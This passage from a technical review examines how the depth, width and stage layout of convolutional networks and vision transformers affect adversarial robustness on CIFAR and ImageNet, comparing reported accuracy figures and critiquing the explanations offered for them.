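| CIFAR-100 | Mądry's objective | 24.42 | 25.20 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.85 | 25.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 26.92 | 28.63 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

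WRN-34-R was better in every case, but PGD exaggerated the gain most when the networks were trained with Mądry's objective on CIFAR-10, the combination Huang and colleagues had used for their search. They also trained both networks with the usual settings, so tuning λ for each width might change the differences.

A different group, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), retested both networks in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* and found that WRN-34-R takes 19.1 billion operations per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12. A standard WRN-46-14 takes a similar number, 18.6 billion. When both were trained with TRADES and tested with AutoAttack, WRN-34-R was more accurate than WRN-46-14 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 (53.23% against 52.63%) and by only 0.03 points on CIFAR-100 (26.31% against 26.28%), though it had only about half as many parameters.

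Shrinking the last stage also worked in other convolutional networks. In VGG-11, it cut the parameters from 9.23 to 5.83 million and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.84% to 40.65%. DenseNet-121 gained only 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues report a gain for a third network, found by an automated search called DARTS, but the AutoAttack figures for its reduced version are identical to those for the reduced DenseNet, probably because of a copying error.

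### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit as a trade-off. A network needs capacity to fit attacked pictures, but extra width and depth can make its output respond more steeply to the input. For a network with n layers of random weights, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where h_j is the number of units in layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs and σ = 0.1 contributes a factor of 2. If it has 400 of each and σ stays the same, the factor is 4.

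However, σ usually shrinks as layers get wider. Under the common He initialization, σ is √(2/h), so the factor is about 2.8 at any width. The bound therefore grows with width only if training undoes this scaling. Like the earlier bound on the gradient, it is only an upper limit.

The bound also doesn't explain why the last stage is special. In the version for convolutional layers, cutting any stage's width to 40% multiplies the factor for nearly every layer in that stage by about 0.63. The theory therefore gives as much reason to narrow the first stage as the last, but narrowing the first stage reduced robustness.

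Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how steeply trained networks respond. They attacked each test picture with PGD, added up the absolute changes in a block's output values, and divided by the largest change to any pixel value. Averaged over the pictures, this gives an "empirical Lipschitz constant" for the block. They found that:

- Within a stage, the value rose from block to block. It fell at the start of the next stage.
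- Narrowing the first stage lowered the value there but not for the network as a whole.
- Narrowing the second stage lowered both, but did not improve standard accuracy, stability or robust accuracy.
- WRN-34-R had higher values than WRN-34-12 in the first two stages, but lower values in the last stage and at the final output.

The result for the second stage shows that a less steep network is not necessarily more robust. The values for single blocks are also hard to compare, because each is a sum of changes over the block's outputs and so depends on how many outputs there are. In WRN-34-10, a block has 163,840 outputs in the first stage, 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third, so the sum would halve from each stage to the next even if every output changed by the same amount. WRN-34-R has more channels than WRN-34-12 in the first two stages and fewer in the last, and this difference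 alone could produce the pattern in the blocks.

Every network's final output has ten values, so comparing the networks there is fairer. This comparison supports the idea that a smaller last stage makes the output less steep, although less confident predictions would have the same effect.

### A rule for depth and width together

Huang, Lu and colleagues ran a larger search on CIFAR-10, with 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width. Robust accuracy rose more consistently with total depth than with total width (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.22). The most robust networks again had a small last stage. On average, their three stages had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

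They then varied the balance between depth and width while keeping the amount of computation fixed. Robustness was highest when the total number of blocks and the sum of the widening factors were in the ratio 7:3, and it fell quickly in even deeper networks. The ratio for WRN-34-10 is 15:30, so a network that follows the 7:3 rule is much deeper and narrower. Their smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. By the same calculation as before, a WideResNet with this shape has about 1.6, 12.4 and 4.7 million parameters in those stages. The middle stage is the largest, as it is with widths 10, 10 and 4.

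Kumano and colleagues found that wide, shallow networks were more robust than deep, narrow ones, which seems to contradict this preference for depth. But their networks were fully connected, and the narrow ones lost information in a fixed random first layer.

The full RobustResNet design combines the scaling rule with a new type of block. The table compares its robust accuracy with that of standard WideResNets using about the same amount of compute, measured under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after training with TRADES.

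| Operations per picture | WideResNet | RobustResNet |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion | 51.66% (36.5 million parameters) | 54.42% (19.2 million) |
| About 10 billion | 51.97% (66.5 million) | 55.49% (39.0 million) |
| About 19 billion | 52.63% (128 million) | 55.84% (75.9 million) |
| About 39 billion | 52.80% (267 million) | 56.29% (147 million) |

At the largest size, the gain in robustness comes almost entirely from the new block. Putting it into a WRN-70-16 without changing the depths or widths raised robust accuracy under the C&W attack from 54.52% to 57.78%. Also applying the scaling rule raised accuracy only slightly further, to 57.9%, and cut the parameters from 270 million to 147 million. For large networks with this block, the rule therefore mainly saves parameters.

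### Which rules hold on ImageNet?

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for rules that also work on ImageNet, where networks usually have four stages. For each stage except the last, they divided the number of channels by the number of blocks, then averaged the results. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so its average is 32. The most robust of their randomly generated networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5.

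Peng and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels in its four stages. The ratio of channels to blocks averages 9 over the first three stages. The number of parameters barely changed, but robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 30.59% to 33.87%. Huang and colleagues had narrowed the last stage of a ResNet-50 and widened the others to keep the size the same. With the same type of training and attack, this raised robust accuracy by 0.66 points, from 30.48% to 31.14%. Most of Peng and colleagues' larger gain therefore probably comes from making the earlier stages deeper and narrower.

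Some of it may also come from extra computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists an earlier network from Peng's group that has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but uses 6.3 billion operations per image instead of 4.1 billion.

The table compares four design choices on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block is a small added network that strengthens or weakens whole channels. SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

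| Choice | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller last stage | Gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points, AutoAttack | Gain of 0.7 points, PGD |
| Deeper and narrower | Helps at equal computation | Gain of 3.3 points, PGD, together with a one-block last stage |
| Standard SE block | Loss of 0.6 points, C&W | Gain of 2.1 points, PGD |
| SiLU | Usually no gain with basic training | Gain of 3.5 points, PGD |

The two rules about shape hold in both settings, while the effects of SE blocks and SiLU depend on the setting. Peng and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on SE blocks to the size of the added network. In their tests on WideResNets, larger SE blocks worked better and only very small ones did harm. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues made SE blocks helpful by adding a shortcut around them.

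Together, Peng and colleagues' changes raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 34.96% to 44.14% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank as networks and datasets grew. With a million generated images, the gain was 3.5 points for WRN-28-10 and 1.3 for WRN-70-16. With 50 million, WRN-70-16 gained only 0.4 points. Good design seems to matter less for large networks trained on plenty of data.

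### Vision transformers

A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and processes them with a series of identical blocks, so its parameters are spread evenly over its depth and it has no last stage to shrink. Singh and colleagues compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with four stages. The table gives their results on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. All the networks first process the image with a few convolutional layers, and the "isotropic" ConvNeXt has identical blocks like a ViT.

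| Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.8 million | 48.08% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 23.0 million | 45.90% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 49.46% |
| ViT-B | 87.1 million | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 56.14% |

Dividing the network into stages seems to help ConvNeXt, although the version with stages has about a quarter more parameters. But the ViT does nearly as well without stages. ViT-B was more robust than ConvNeXt-B to ℓ2 attacks (56.30% against 49.12%), which were not used to train any of the networks. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". An earlier paper, *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), found a larger gap in favour of convolution, with 46.2% for a ConvNeXt and 41.7% for a transformer called XCiT. It also reports that a fairly small design change raised a ResNet-50 to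 44.0%.

Small changes at the input can matter more than where the other parameters go. Replacing ViT-S's patch layer with convolutional layers added only 0.7 million parameters but raised robust accuracy by four points. The training recipe mattered even more. Starting from a normally trained network, heavier data augmentation and longer training raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6% without changing its architecture.

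### Automated search

Automated searches might find better arrangements than these rules, but so far they offer limited evidence about where parameters should go. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space. The best network had a robust accuracy of 48.2% against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, and the best found by a random search of 150 networks averaged about 47%. The networks differ only in the operations inside a small repeated unit, so the results don't show how large each stage should be.

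Candidates can be screened using ordinary training, which takes less compute than adversarial training. In the benchmark, the ranking by standard accuracy after ordinary training agreed closely with the ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training (a correlation of 0.97). PGD accuracy after ordinary training was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of only 0.38.

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary search to choose the number, width and connections of the layers. The search trained candidates without attacks and selected for standard accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. The winner had 26.72 million parameters, compared with 3.37 million for NSGA-Net, the network that started the search. After adversarial training, the winner classified 33.96% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. (The abstract's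 40% for the winner counts only images it classified correctly before the attack.) Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed more data and a different training schedule. The larger network was, however, more robust than NSGA-Net to ℓ2 attacks.

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trained one large network containing many smaller ones, then searched for the best of these at a fixed amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, the selected network reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD, against 52.6% for a ResNet-50 trained to imitate a larger robust network. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse (25.9% against 26.5%). The search favoured networks with more parameters for the same computation, which implies more weights in the later stages, where each weight requires less computation. This conflicts with the rule that the last stage should be small, but the comparison is weak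 because the training was different.

The order in which a network gains its parameters may matter more than where they end up. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a narrow ResNet-18 and added channels during adversarial training, mostly in blocks whose existing channels seemed fully used. The resulting network reached 56.94% robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.70% for an ordinary ResNet-18 that required the same amount of computation and had 27% more parameters. When they instead grew the network into a standard ResNet-18, it still reached 56.52%, so choosing where to add the channels contributed at most about 0.4 of the 5.2 points. The rest came from growing the network gradually and smoothing its weights during training, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

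### Sensitive layers and oversized layers

The case for a smaller last stage seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. One last-stage layer of their ResNet-18 had a very high MRC, and changing its weights by a tenth removed almost all the network's robust accuracy. That stage has about 8.4 million of the network's 11.2 million parameters, which is similar to the last stage's share in WRN-34-10.

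The two findings are compatible because a layer can be sensitive to changes in its weights and still have far more weights than it needs. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of 1,000 identical signals, each with a weight of 0.001. The most harmful 10% change to the weights lowers each one to 0.0009, and the output falls by 10%. If the layer instead receives a single signal with a weight of 1, a change of the same relative size lowers that weight to 0.9, and the output again falls by 10%. The two layers are equally sensitive, although 999 of the first layer's weights are unnecessary.

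The experiments also differ in whether the other layers could adapt to the change. Zhu and colleagues altered a trained layer and kept the rest of the network fixed, so the other layers could not compensate. Huang and colleagues trained each smaller network from scratch, so all its layers could adapt to the narrower last stage. Their finding that the network needed a last stage, but that a very small one was enough, fits both results.

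A low MRC is also a poor guide to width. Zhu and colleagues' example of a layer with a low MRC was in the second stage of ResNet-18, but narrowing the early stages made WideResNets less robust. A layer may tolerate small changes because its signals are spread over many channels, and a narrower version might lose that tolerance.

No one has yet made both measurements on the same network. Researchers could train a ResNet-18 with its last stage cut to 40% of its width, then compare its MRC values and robust accuracy under AutoAttack with those of the standard version. If this explanation is right, the narrower layers should be about as sensitive as the originals, and the network should be at least as robust.
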